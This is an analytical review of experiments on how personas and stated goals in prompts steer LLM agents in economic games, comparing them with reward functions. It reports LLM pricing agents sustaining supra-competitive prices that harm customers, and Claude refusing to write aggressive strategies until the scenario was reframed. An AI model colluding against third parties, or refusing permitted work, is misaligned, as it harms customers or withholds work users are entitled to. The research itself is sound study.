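The paper reports that 88.6% of the equilibria Qwen-32B reached without personas and with visible payoffs were Tragedies, but this cannot be right under the paper's own definitions. Qwen-32B reached 88 equilibria in that condition, 34 in the green scenarios and 54 in the tragedy scenarios. The Tragedy is not an equilibrium in any green scenario, so at most 54 of the 88, or 61%, can be Tragedies.

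The 88.6% appears to be the share of equilibria left after subtracting the Green Transitions. Manoranjan and Gaikwad count 10 Green Transitions for Qwen-32B in this condition, which leaves 78 of the 88 equilibria. On those counts, at least 24 of the 78 must be mixtures, such as an outcome where the government regulates but the citizen buys cheap products.

Even 54 may be too many, because a more detailed breakdown of the same 60 tragedy runs lists 54 equilibria but no Tragedies. Either the agents reached other equilibria or the program that sorted the outcomes failed to identify the Tragedies. For their statistical test, Manoranjan and Gaikwad counted every equilibrium in a tragedy scenario as a Tragedy, which gives 93 of 235 equilibria, or 39.6%, for the two Qwen models combined. The paper's main text reports 39.6% for Qwen-7B alone, but by the same method that model's share would be 39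 of 147, or about 27%.

The counts of Green Transitions have a similar problem. For Mistral, without personas and with visible payoffs, the paper lists 133 Green Transitions but only 103 equilibria. Mistral had no Green Transitions in the tragedy scenarios under that condition, so all 133 must have occurred in green scenarios, where every Green Transition is an equilibrium by definition. The figures for which equilibrium the agents reached are therefore unreliable. The rates at which they reached any equilibrium are better evidence because they have no such visible contradiction, though they come from the same analysis.

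### One trait out of five

A simpler experiment changes a number in the persona and keeps the rest of the prompt fixed. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in Large Language Model agents*, Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) used the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits that psychologists measure by questionnaire: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They gave the questionnaire to GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 and averaged each model's answers over five attempts. All three models rated themselves more agreeable and less neurotic than the average person.

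The models then played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, against five programs. One program always cooperated, one always defected and one chose at random. The fourth, tit-for-tat, began by cooperating and then copied the model's previous move. The fifth, grim trigger, cooperated until the model defected and then always defected. Sakai and colleagues wrote the model's five trait scores into the prompt and changed one score at a time to the minimum of 1 or the maximum of 5.

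Agreeableness had by far the largest effect. When it was set to 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated with any of the five opponents. When it was set to 5, cooperation rose, even with opponents that exploited it, though less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4o. Changing the other traits made little difference, except for a weaker effect of extraversion on GPT-3.5.

Whether the persona outweighed the payoffs in this experiment depends on the opponent. Constant defection is the best play against the programs that always cooperate, always defect or choose at random. Against tit-for-tat or grim trigger, it earns 14 points over ten rounds (5 in the first and 1 in each of the rest), compared with 30 for constant cooperation. A model that followed its payoffs would have cooperated with these two for most of the game, so the disagreeable persona overrode the payoffs in those games. Sakai and colleagues describe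 personality steering as a bias rather than full control, which fits the high setting but understates the effect of the low one.

Defecting against everyone does not show what the persona led the models to value. A player that wanted to beat its opponent, not just earn points, would also defect in every round, because it would finish ahead of tit-for-tat by 14 to 9. A model that merely applied the stereotype that disagreeable people defect would behave the same way.

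Agreeableness may matter most because it nearly tells the agent which move to make. Sakai and colleagues define it in terms of empathy, cooperativeness and tolerance, and one of the two moves in the game is to cooperate. How an open or conscientious person would play is much less clear. If this is right, another trait should matter more in a game where it favours a particular option. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) offers some support from a foraging task in which bolder positions brought both higher rewards and a greater chance of capture. Personas described as risk-averse, neutral or risk-taking changed how Llama-3.3-70B agents played, and pairs more willing to take risks earned more per trial.

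In one condition, Sakai and colleagues gave each model its own trait scores from the questionnaire, unchanged. This changed how the models played, which suggests that the scores had not captured how they already played. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o cooperated more with the opponents that always defected or played at random, and earned less as a result. GPT-5 had often defected in the last round, when the opponent could no longer retaliate, but with its own scores in the prompt, its cooperation with the three friendlier programs rose to nearly 100% and its payoffs fell.

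The models' questionnaire answers therefore predicted their default play poorly, but adding those answers to the prompt changed how they played. Sakai and colleagues ran GPT-5 at minimum reasoning effort, so the results may not hold when the model reasons about the game at length.

### Some models barely respond

Personas are often written as short biographies instead of scores. Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, wrote 20 of them, including a student who believes the best of everyone, a car salesman who always thinks of his own gain and a young man who retaliates when betrayed. Four open models played each persona at two randomness settings, which gave 160 sessions of 15 rounds. In each round the agent and its partner exchanged a message in Portuguese and then chose to split or steal, with the payoffs of an ordinary prisoner's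 dilemma. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini played the partner, with instructions on how to talk but not on how to choose.

Both players split in about 74% of the rounds, and one player exploited the other in fewer than 11%. Play differed greatly between models. Phi4 and Ministral split in every round of most sessions, regardless of the randomness setting. The two Gemma models varied their play more, sometimes punishing a steal or copying the partner's last move.

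Leon and colleagues sorted the personas into five groups by their dominant traits. Trusting and dutiful personas cooperated most consistently. Exploitation was most common among the self-interested personas and a group called "analytical". The analytical group contains only two personas, a detached rationalist and a risk-lover who prefers a large reward to a safe one, so its result is weak evidence about analytical personas in general. The risk-lover's biography is also close to a recommendation to steal.

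These differences are modest for such varied characters. A quarter of the personas were self-interested by design, and mutual splits were their most common outcome too. But every agent had a persona, so there is no baseline for measuring what the personas added. The experiment also didn't control how friendly the partner was, and in a repeated game a friendly partner makes cooperation worth continuing even for a selfish player. Ministral agents also tended to announce their decision at the end of their message, which let the partner see a choice that was supposed to be secret.

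The conversations partly matched the choices. Talk of friendship tended to accompany a split, and the partner talked more about money and vengeance when it chose to steal. An earlier betrayal could have caused both the angry words and the next steal, so this does not show that the talk influenced the choice. The emotional tone of the messages was mostly neutral or happy whatever the players chose, which made it a poor predictor of their choices.

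### When the reasons change and the choice does not

The ultimatum game more clearly separates a persona's effect on words from its effect on choices. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money. The other, the responder, accepts or rejects the division, and if they reject it, neither player gets anything. In *When artificial minds negotiate* (Ferraz, Olah and colleagues, 2026), the proposer had €40 and could either offer an equal split or keep €32 and offer €8. Responders always received the €8 offer.

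Ferraz and colleagues wrote five personas of increasing selfishness. The lowest puts fairness and cooperation above personal gain. The highest ruthlessly pursues its own interests and may even enjoy other people's suffering. Seventeen open models played both roles, with about 170,000 decisions in each role. The table gives percentages averaged over the models:

| Selfishness of the persona | Proposers offering an equal split | Responders accepting €8 |
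|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (lowest) | 91 | 69 |
| Level 3 | 42 | 92 |
| Level 5 (highest) | 17 | 75 |

Proposers followed the persona closely. Among people, the share of fair offers fell from 90% to 34% as personalities became more selfish, and it fell even more steeply among the proposers. Responders showed no steady trend, and their acceptance rate was only slightly higher at the top of the scale than at the bottom.

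Each model wrote a short justification for its decision, and in both roles these justifications followed the persona. The share that mentioned fairness fell from 89% at the lowest level of selfishness to 9% at the highest, and the share that mentioned gain rose from 30% to 73%. Responders sounded more selfish as the persona became more selfish, although their choices did not show the same pattern.

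Ferraz and colleagues infer that the models reason according to the persona but that something else, perhaps their training, constrains the final choice. The order of the answer weakens this inference, because the models had to give their decision before their justification, which therefore came too late to influence it. Unless a model worked through the problem before answering, its justification shows only how it defends a choice in character.

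They attribute the difference between the roles to the payoffs. In their view, a responder weighing €8 against nothing has little room for interpretation, while a proposer faces a more ambiguous decision. But proposers also saw the exact amounts, and their uncertainty was about whether the responder would accept.

A different explanation is that an agent's selfishness should affect what it proposes but not how it responds. Suppose an agent gives weight w to the other player's payoff and 1 − w to its own. As a proposer that expects acceptance, it values the equal split at 20 and the unequal one at 32(1 − w) + 8w, or 32 − 24w, so it prefers the equal split when w is above 0.5. As a responder to the unequal split, it values rejection at 0 and acceptance at 8(1 − w) + 32w, which is positive for every w from 0 to 1, so it should always accept.

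On this view, flat acceptance can be consistent with the persona. A reason to reject has to come from something else, such as a wish to punish unfairness or harm the other player. The lowest persona might reject out of a sense of justice, and the highest out of spite. This could explain why acceptance was lower at both ends of the scale than in the middle, though the experiment did not test it. Ferraz and colleagues are inconsistent about how selfish responders behave. Their introduction describes selfish people as more willing to accept an unfair offer, but in their results acceptance falls sharply as selfishness rises.

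In a smaller test, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 played much like an agent with an altruism weight. It always offered equal splits at the two lowest levels of selfishness and unequal splits at the other three, and it accepted every offer. GPT-4.1 made the same offers but accepted erratically. With only two options, a changing weight would produce a sudden switch, so the switch does not mean that the model failed to distinguish the five levels. Many other sets of values would also fit so few choices.

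Average acceptance among the 17 open models was flat, but individual models differed. Five accepted every offer at every level of selfishness. In others, the persona changed responders' choices as well as their words, though acceptance did not always move in the same direction. The level of selfishness alone accounted for 4% of the variation among responders and 37% among proposers. Differences in how individual models reacted to it accounted for another 26% among responders.

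Ferraz and colleagues rewrote the personas to spell out what each would do in the game. The fair-minded responder was now written to feel compelled to answer greed even at a cost, and the ruthless one to consider €8 better than nothing. Responders' choices then began to follow the selfishness scale. In the five models they tested this way, the average correlation between selfishness and acceptance went from −0.29 to +0.46. The correlation between selfishness and fair offers changed less, from −0.57 to −0.70, because the proposers' original personas already favoured one of the options.

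A persona can be made more detailed without naming the move. *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (2025) built personas from 21 measures of economic behaviour, which brought play in the ultimatum game closer to that of people, especially among responders. The rewritten personas in Ferraz and colleagues' experiment instead moved responders further from human acceptance rates in every model tested. Agents followed those personas largely because the text stated what they should want from the €8, which is close to giving them a goal.

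## What changes when the prompt states the agent's goal?

A stated goal, such as "maximise your own total points", resembles a reward because it specifies a quantity to pursue. Anyone who knows the payoffs can work out which choices best serve the goal and check afterwards how well the agent met it.

However, a stated goal doesn't include a rule for learning from results. A Q-learner raises its estimate of an action's value when the action earns more than expected, even without a model of why it worked. A prompted agent gets its earnings only as text in the next prompt, and has to draw the right conclusion from them. A developer could instead fine-tune the model on a chosen utility function, but the goal would then be a reward again.

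In 2023, researchers began writing goals into prompts for economic games. John Horton, an economist who proposed using language models as stand-ins for human subjects, told agents to care only about fairness, only about efficiency (the players' total payoff) or only about themselves. The most capable GPT-3 model he tried largely followed these instructions, while smaller ones hardly reacted to them. That year, Steve Phelps and Yvan Russell also gave GPT-3.5 prompts for altruism, cooperation, competitiveness and selfishness. The model acted out altruism and selfishness to some extent, but had trouble making its cooperation depend on what its partner did, perhaps because conditional cooperation requires a plan that covers several rounds, while "be selfish" nearly determines the choice in a simple game.

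### Two sellers with the same instruction

Pricing games test a stated goal more thoroughly, because the goal is a number and the agent has to discover how to raise it. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents run competing firms for 300 periods. In each period both agents set a price, and a formula determined how many units each firm sold. At prices p₁ and p₂, firm 1 sells

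q₁ = 100 · e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [ e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1 ]

The 1 at the end stands for customers who buy from neither firm. Each unit costs 1 to make, so the firm's profit is (p₁ − 1) · q₁.

Two prices serve as benchmarks. The Nash equilibrium price for a single period is 1.47. At 1.92, the two firms' combined profit is as high as it can be, so a monopolist who owned both would choose it. If each firm could charge only one of these two prices, the formula would give roughly these profits, with A's first:

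| | B charges 1.92 | B charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| A charges 1.92 | 34, 34 | 12, 37 |
| A charges 1.47 | 37, 12 | 22, 22 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which charging the high price counts as cooperating. Unlike in most social dilemmas, cooperation between the players harms other people, because customers pay the higher price.

As in any repeated prisoner's dilemma, the threat of retaliation can make cooperation worthwhile. If a firm's price cut leads its rival to charge 1.47 from then on, the firm gains 3 once and loses 12 in every later period. A firm that cares only about its own long-run profit may therefore have good reason to keep its price high if it expects retaliation, so its price depends on that expectation as well as on its goal.

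The agents had to work this out without the formula. Each prompt gave the agent its cost, a price ceiling, and up to 100 periods of both firms' prices and its own sales and profits. It also included notes the agent had written for itself in the previous period. The agents could communicate only through prices, and the prompt did not reveal that the rival was a computer program.

The notes partly take the place of training updates. In a simpler test with a single firm, GPT-4 settled at the most profitable price in all 12 runs when it kept its notes, but in only 6 of 12 when Fish and colleagues erased them after every period. The model's ability mattered at least as much. Four other models of that generation had the same goal in three single-firm runs each, and none of them settled at that price.

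### One goal, two endings

Fish and her co-authors told every agent in the two-firm experiment that its top priority was to "set prices which maximize the user's profit in the long run". They then added one of two passages, both of which recommended exploring many pricing strategies. The profitability prompt, P1, also repeated the goal and added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The undercutting prompt, P2, suggested trying risky or aggressive options and noted that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". It also advised the agent to settle on a strategy only once it was confident that no other would earn more.

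They ran each version 21 times, with both firms using the same prompt, and averaged the last 50 periods. Under the undercutting prompt, the average price was 1.69 and the average profit 28.6 per firm, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels. Under the profitability prompt, prices were substantially higher, in some runs above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level.

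Both passages concern the profit of the agent's own user. Neither contains a request to collude or any mention of the rival's profit, retaliation or price wars. Fish and colleagues use "collusion" broadly, for prices above the competitive level that learning algorithms reach without anyone designing them to. An agent can reach such prices just by pursuing the goal it was given.

Only one of the two passages mentions that lower prices increase sales, so the passages could have worked by giving the agents different information. To check this, Fish and her co-authors asked fresh agents whether undercutting a competitor typically increases sales. With either prompt, the agents answered yes in all 20 attempts, so the undercutting prompt repeated something the model could already state without it.

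It is unclear which words were responsible, because the passages differ in several respects. A similar experiment with auctions varied less of the wording. Two agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same amount to both, and the winner paid its own bid. All the prompts stated the same long-run profit goal and gave the same advice about exploring. They differed only in which obvious fact about auctions the agents were told to keep in mind, either that lower bids mean lower payments or that higher bids are more likely to win. Agents reminded about payments earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value, and those reminded about winning earned 0.6%. Each version had only 12 runs.

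### Did the agents fear a price war?

The agents' notes offer a possible explanation. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one, and about 60% of these came from agents with the profitability prompt. The notes contained more than 88,000 sentences in total, so mentions of a price war were rare.

Fish and colleagues tested whether the agent's notes influenced its prices. They returned finished runs to an early period, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its other notes and asked it for a price again. The new prices were 0.039 higher on average. When they instead inserted a plan to undercut the rival, prices fell by 0.038. Both versions erased the same notes, so the erasure cannot explain why prices moved in opposite directions. The shifts are small, about 4% of the gap between cost and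 the monopoly price, but each reflects only one inserted sentence and one pricing decision.

Evidence that the agents punished price cuts is weaker. Under the profitability prompt, an agent whose rival charged 0.10 less in one period charged about 0.01 less in the next, which is too small a cut to call a price war. Under the undercutting prompt, the response was only about 0.002. Agents might have responded more harshly to cuts that never happened, which these averages would not show.

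A replication casts more doubt on this part of the explanation. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) used the same prompts and market with the model DeepSeek-V3.1. The profitability prompt again produced higher prices and profits, but the agents with the undercutting prompt now responded more strongly to their rivals. This reverses the pattern of retaliation that was supposed to support the higher prices.

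Prices were also lower overall in the replication. Under the profitability prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, compared with 29% under the undercutting prompt. But newer models can still charge high prices. In February 2026, Fish and her co-authors gave the profitability prompt to GPT-5.2, which charged 1.79 on average and earned 27.2 per firm. They did not test the undercutting prompt on GPT-5.2, so the result does not show whether the model is equally sensitive to wording.

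A GPT-4 firm given the profitability prompt did well against a rival with the same prompt, but worse against a rival with the undercutting prompt. The undercutting rival charged less and earned more than the firm did. A user who wants the highest profit therefore cannot judge the wording of a goal without knowing how the competitor's agent will play.

### Patience as a phrase and as a number

A goal can naturally specify how much an agent values future profit, which the discount factor sets in trained agents. Fish and colleagues added to the goal in the undercutting prompt that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. The price hardly changed, falling from 1.69 to 1.68. Notes that mentioned price wars became 1.7 times as common, and the researchers speculate that a sentence about discounting the future led the model to write more about the future.

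This does not mean that the agents ignored their goal. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, derive how patient two firms must be to sustain a high price if they can choose only between a high and a competitive price, and if any cut leads to the competitive price for good. The high price is sustainable if both firms have a discount factor δ that satisfies

δ ≥ (profit from cutting − profit at the high price) / (profit from cutting − profit at the competitive price)

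With the profits in the table above, this comes to (37 − 34)/(37 − 22), or 0.2. The phrase in the prompt is compatible with a δ of 0.99 or 0.1, since a firm with either value prefers money sooner. So a rational agent could have read the phrase and kept its price unchanged.

Keppo and colleagues instead put the discount factor, δ, into the prompt. Their agents used a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion weights, and each condition had ten runs. Two agents with δ = 0.95 settled at an average price of 1.80. Two agents with δ = 0, for which only the current period should matter, settled at 1.47, the competitive price. When one agent of each kind played together, the average price ended at 1.62.

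Here the stated goal worked much as the same parameter should in a trained agent. The evidence is limited because 0 and 0.95 are extremes, and a model might have treated them as labels for "greedy" and "patient" without weighing one period against another. Values close to the threshold, on either side, would test this more strictly.

Prices also depended on the partner. When the patient agent faced a Q-learning agent that had trained in the same market and whose estimates were then frozen, their prices did not settle within 1,000 periods, and the lower price ended at about 1.51. When the Q-learner kept learning, the lower price ended at about 1.58.

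### Telling the agents not to collude

If a passing remark about profitability can raise prices, a direct instruction might lower them. Keppo and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini by telling agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how. Average prices over five runs per condition were:

| Pair of agents | Ordinary prompt | Told to avoid collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 2.31 | 1.04 |
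| Both short-sighted | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 2.00 | 1.05 |
| One without the rival's past prices | 2.09 | 1.44 |

The instruction clearly had an effect, but in three of the four conditions it lowered prices far below the competitive level of 1.47, to just above cost. By the demand formula, two firms that charge 1.04 earn about a tenth of what they would earn at the competitive price. The agents still had the goal of maximising their profit, and they could have avoided collusion without giving up most of it.

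GPT-5-mini also pursued its ordinary goal badly. The two patient agents charged 2.31, well above the monopoly price, and lost so many customers that their profit was only about 7% higher than at the competitive price. The short-sighted agents charged 1.05 without any instruction about collusion, although a higher price would have earned them more even in the current period. The model seems to have responded to patience with very high prices, and to both short-sightedness and the ban on collusion with very low ones. These results come from only a few runs of one model, so they are better evidence that an instruction can push prices too far than of how far it usually pushes them.

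Garra compared a milder text with a change to the payoffs. The text was a warning that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and that persistently high prices might lead to penalties. It neither prohibited collusion nor changed the goal. In another condition, the prompt stayed the same but the program subtracted a penalty from each firm's profit:

reported profit = profit − (chance of detection) × (accumulated overcharge)

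The chance of detection rose when average prices stayed well above the competitive level over 25 periods, and also when they increased. The accumulated overcharge grew with every sale above the competitive price and faded by a tenth each period. The agents knew nothing about this formula and saw only the reduced profit. Average prices over seven runs per condition were:

| | Profitability prompt | Undercutting prompt |
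|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.73 | 1.40 |
| Warning in the prompt | 1.58 | 1.45 |
| Hidden penalty | 1.51 | 1.43 |

Both interventions moved prices under the profitability prompt closer to the competitive price of 1.47, and the penalty had the larger effect. Garra searched the agents' notes in the penalty condition and found no clear sign that they had recognised a regulator. The agents apparently noticed that high prices now earned less and lowered them, in pursuit of the same goal. No algorithm used the reduced profit to update the agents, so strictly speaking the penalty changed the payoff and not a reward, but it affected behaviour as a change of reward is supposed to.

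These results don't establish that payoffs work better than words. With seven runs, the difference between 1.58 and 1.51 could be chance, and a stronger warning or a weaker penalty might have reversed the order. The instruction Keppo's team used was also only words, and it had a much larger effect, though on a different model. Garra's third intervention, a new competitor that set random prices near the old competitive level, reduced prices more than either the warning or the penalty. That is partly expected, because a third firm makes the market more competitive whatever the agents' goals are.

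### Asking for aggression or cooperation

Designers often state a goal more loosely than "maximise profit". Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for aggressive, cooperative or neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models wrote each strategy in ordinary language instead of choosing individual moves. GPT-4o then turned the strategy into a computer program, which let the researchers inspect and test it before using it. Each model wrote 25 strategies per attitude in each of three prompting styles.

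The strategies played matches of 1,000 rounds with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Under the simplest prompt, GPT-4o's strategies earned these average payoffs per round:

| Opponent | Aggressive strategy | Cooperative strategy | Neutral strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1.81 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| Cooperative | 2.09 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| Neutral | 2.26 | 2.99 | 2.99 |

Only the request for aggression made much difference. Cooperative and neutral strategies were both roughly tit-for-tat, so they cooperated with each other in almost every round. Willis and colleagues suggest that the models either cannot distinguish the two attitudes in this game or lean towards cooperation even when asked to be neutral, perhaps because of training meant to align them with human values. An instruction can therefore appear to work when the model would have done the same without it.

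The word "aggressive" does not specify whether an agent should beat its opponent or collect the most points, and these goals call for different play here. The aggressive strategies beat cooperative opponents by 2.09 to 1.55, but a cooperative strategy in their place would have earned 3.00, so they succeeded only if the goal was to beat the opponent. Claude's aggressive strategies earned even fewer points against cooperative opponents, at 1.42.

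Willis and his co-authors then let success determine which strategies spread. They had each of 12 players play all the others. They then picked one player, with a probability proportional to its total payoff, and replaced a randomly chosen player with a copy of it. They repeated this until all 12 had the same attitude, and ran the whole process 100 times for each setting.

If attitude made no difference, aggression would take over in about a third of the runs that began with equal numbers. Under the simplest prompt, it did so in 14% of them for GPT-4o and 4% for Claude. When eight of the 12 players began as aggressive, aggression would take over in two-thirds of runs by chance, and it did so in 66% for GPT-4o and 36% for Claude. Aggression does better when most players are aggressive because cooperative players do badly in such groups, as the first row of the table shows. A population of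 GPT-4o agents that starts out mostly aggressive may therefore stay aggressive, even though all of them would earn more by cooperating.

Better prompting sometimes helped the aggressive strategies. In one of the three styles, the model criticised its own strategy and then rewrote it. This raised what GPT-4o's aggressive strategies earned against cooperative ones from 2.09 to 2.57, mainly because the revised versions cooperated more. Random mistakes gave aggression a further advantage in most settings. With self-criticism and an equal start, aggression took over in 37% of Claude's runs when each move had a 10% chance of flipping, compared with 16% without mistakes. Willis and colleagues suspect that mistakes help aggression because the opponent can no longer be sure that a defection was deliberate.

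Claude refused some requests before any game began. It often would not write an aggressive strategy for an early version of one scenario, in which academics could share or hide their findings. The refusals stopped when the researchers changed the setting to commercial engineering. This problem does not arise with a reward function, because a learning algorithm has no way to refuse its reward signal.

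### Bad goals and badly followed goals

A reward can train agents to behave in ways their designers didn't want. In the Pong experiment described earlier, agents that lost points whenever the ball went out learned not to serve. They scored well because the reward omitted something the designers cared about.

High prices under the profitability prompt are a failure of the same kind. The agents raised the user's profit as instructed, and the goal did not mention customers or competition law. Fish and colleagues built on earlier experiments in which Q-learning agents rewarded with profit also learned to charge more than the competitive price, so the problem is not specific to prompts. In both cases, the remedy is to add the missing consideration to the goal or the reward.

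GPT-5-mini's prices near cost are a different problem, because they served neither the stated goal of profit nor any sensible reading of the ban on collusion. A trained agent can also get stuck playing poorly, but each low reward reduces its estimate of the value of the action that produced it. The GPT-5-mini runs ended early only once the two firms' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods, so the agents could see a long record of tiny profits but had no update rule to force a change.

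The effect of a correction is also harder to predict for a prompt than for a reward. A designer can halve a penalty in a reward and train again, but there is no obvious way to write half of "avoid collusion". Behaviour can still change suddenly when a number is adjusted, as the length of Pong rallies did, but the designer can search for the value at which the change happens. In principle, a designer could do the same with the discount factor in Keppo and colleagues' prompts.

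Asking the model about its intentions cannot replace such tests. In October 2024, Fish and her co-authors asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion if it helped set prices, and it answered that it would not. A merchant could believe that answer and still end up with an agent that keeps prices high.

When the goal is a number, the designer can tell a bad goal from a goal followed badly by comparing what the agent earned with the most it could have earned. An agent that causes harm while earning close to the maximum has a bad goal, whereas one that falls far short has followed its goal badly. When the prompt says "be aggressive" or "be cooperative", the designer can't make this comparison until someone decides how to measure aggression or cooperation.

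## In what sense could a prompt be equivalent to a reward?

A model told to "be cooperative" may play as though its reward had changed, even though the instruction contains no number. Calling the prompt equivalent to a reward could mean that it changes what the agent values, that it guides the agent towards a move that was already best, or only that it makes some moves more likely. Reward theory has an exact version of each idea, and the three versions have different implications for the agent's choices in other games. The guidance version fails even in games where each player moves once.

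### A change in what the agent values

The altruism weight w, the share of a player's concern that goes to the other player's payoff, is a simple model of a change in values. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player with this weight values its options as follows:

| The other player | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Cooperating is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
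| Cooperates | 3 | 5(1 − w) | w is above 0.4 |
| Defects | 5w | 1 | w is above 0.2 |

The thresholds match the two motives for defecting that Leibo and colleagues distinguished. Fear of a defector disappears at 0.2, and greed towards a cooperator at 0.4.

When w is below 0.2, the players still value the outcomes as they would in a prisoner's dilemma. Between 0.2 and 0.4, the game becomes a snowdrift game, where each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. At w = 0.3, for example, exploiting a cooperator is worth 3.5 to a player, mutual cooperation 3, being exploited 1.5 and mutual defection 1. Above 0.4, cooperating is best whatever the other player does, as in prisoner's delight.

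A prompt could therefore change an agent's values without changing its play. Two players whose weights rose from 0 to 0.15 would still defect every time if they always chose their best reply. In the snowdrift range, a player's best move also depends on what it expects the other to do. A player with a weight of 0.3 should defect if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to cooperate, and cooperate if it thinks this is less than 50% likely. A prompt that changed only this expectation could change the player's move without changing its weight.

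Different numbers can also describe the same preferences. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) discusses an older measure called the selfishness level. If α times the players' total payoff is added to each player's own payoff, the selfishness level is the smallest α that makes the best joint outcome an equilibrium. Here mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium when 3 + 6α reaches 5 + 5α, at α = 2. Each player then counts its own payoff three times and the other's twice, so the other's share is 2/5, which is again the threshold of 0.4.

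Willis and colleagues propose a contract instead of altruism. Before the game, the players commit to hand over part of whatever they earn, keeping the largest share that still makes cooperation the best choice. In this prisoner's dilemma that share is 60%, by the same arithmetic. Unlike altruism, the contract changes what the players receive, so even a selfish player has a reason to cooperate. Willis and colleagues object that extra rewards for good behaviour often come only from the agent's own disposition. The same objection applies to a prompt, because it transfers nothing between players, and an agent that it makes generous earns less whenever another player exploits it.

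A change in values has consequences beyond the game in which someone observes it. If mutual cooperation pays R, exploiting a cooperator T, being exploited S and mutual defection P, the general thresholds are

- against a cooperator: w > (T − R)/(T − S)
- against a defector: w > (P − S)/(T − S)

Lowering the payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 2.6 raises the weight an agent needs to cooperate with a cooperator from 0.4 to 0.48. An agent with a weight of 0.45 should therefore cooperate with a cooperator in the original game and defect against one in the new game. An agent that cooperates in both games either has a higher weight or has no such weight.

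GPT-4's choices in Lorè and Heydari's experiment fit this reading rather well. In the business story, it played all four games much as a selfish player expecting cooperation would, and among friends it played as a player with a high weight would. But a model that had learned to cooperate with friends regardless of the payoffs would have produced the same results. To distinguish these two explanations, an experiment needs payoffs at which even a generous player should refuse to cooperate.

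### Guidance that leaves the best choice alone

People who train agents often add rewards for progress, because an agent rewarded only at the end learns slowly. A careless addition can change which behaviour is best. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) give the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and gains 100 at its goal. If each step towards the goal brings 3 extra points, a step forward gains 2 points and a step back loses 1. The bicycle can then gain a point each time it goes forward and back, and can repeat this forever instead of reaching the goal. In a real experiment that Klassen quotes, an agent with a bonus of this kind rode in circles around its starting point.

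The slides present a paper of the same title by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, who found in 1999 a form of bonus that avoids the problem. The designer gives every state s of the game a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to the reward for moving from s to s′ the term

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the agent's discount factor. If the bicycle's potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, a step forward is again worth 2, but a step back now costs 4. Going forward and back loses 2 points, exactly as it did without the bonus.

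Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding such a term never changes which policies are best, where a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A later proof, by Asmuth, Littman and Zinkov in 2008, adds up the extra rewards along any path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. The remaining term depends only on the starting state, which the agent does not choose, so all policies gain or lose the same amount and their ranking does not change. If the game has an end, nothing cancels the last potential, so Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, require the potential of every final state to be zero.

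In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a designer might assign a potential of 4 to the state "both cooperated last round" and zero to all others. Without discounting, two players who start to cooperate each collect 4 extra points. They get no further bonus while they keep cooperating, and they lose the 4 points when either defects or the game ends. The bonus can draw a learner's attention to cooperation early on, but it can't make cooperation more profitable overall.

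Potential-based shaping has even less room to change behaviour in a one-shot game. The player starts in s₀, makes one move and reaches a final state with potential zero, so the added term is −Φ(s₀) whichever move it makes. For example, if Φ(s₀) is −2, the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 become 7, 5, 3 and 2. Against a cooperator, defecting still earns 2 points more than cooperating, and against a defector it still earns 1 point more. A player that chooses at random, with probabilities set by these differences, should also play exactly as before.

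A prompt that changes choices in a one-shot game therefore cannot be potential-based shaping. Such shaping can't explain GPT-4's jump from 0 to 99% cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because Lorè and Heydari described a single encounter. This holds only if adding the same number to every payoff doesn't affect the player, which needs to be tested separately for language models.

Giving the final states different potentials can make cooperation the better choice. With a potential of 3 after cooperating, zero everywhere else and no discounting, cooperation is worth 6 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 3 instead of 0 against a defector, which is more than defection is worth in either case. But this is equivalent to adding a bonus of 3 points for cooperating, and the guarantee no longer holds.

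A better objection is that a language model takes many steps to make a single move, because it writes its answer one token at a time. If each token counts as an action and the text so far as the state, the shaping terms can vary from step to step. Their sum, discounted by any fixed factor or not at all, is still −Φ(s₀) for every complete answer, so an answer that ends in "cooperate" gains nothing over one that ends in "defect". Shaping might help a learner find the best answer sooner, but it cannot change which answer is best.

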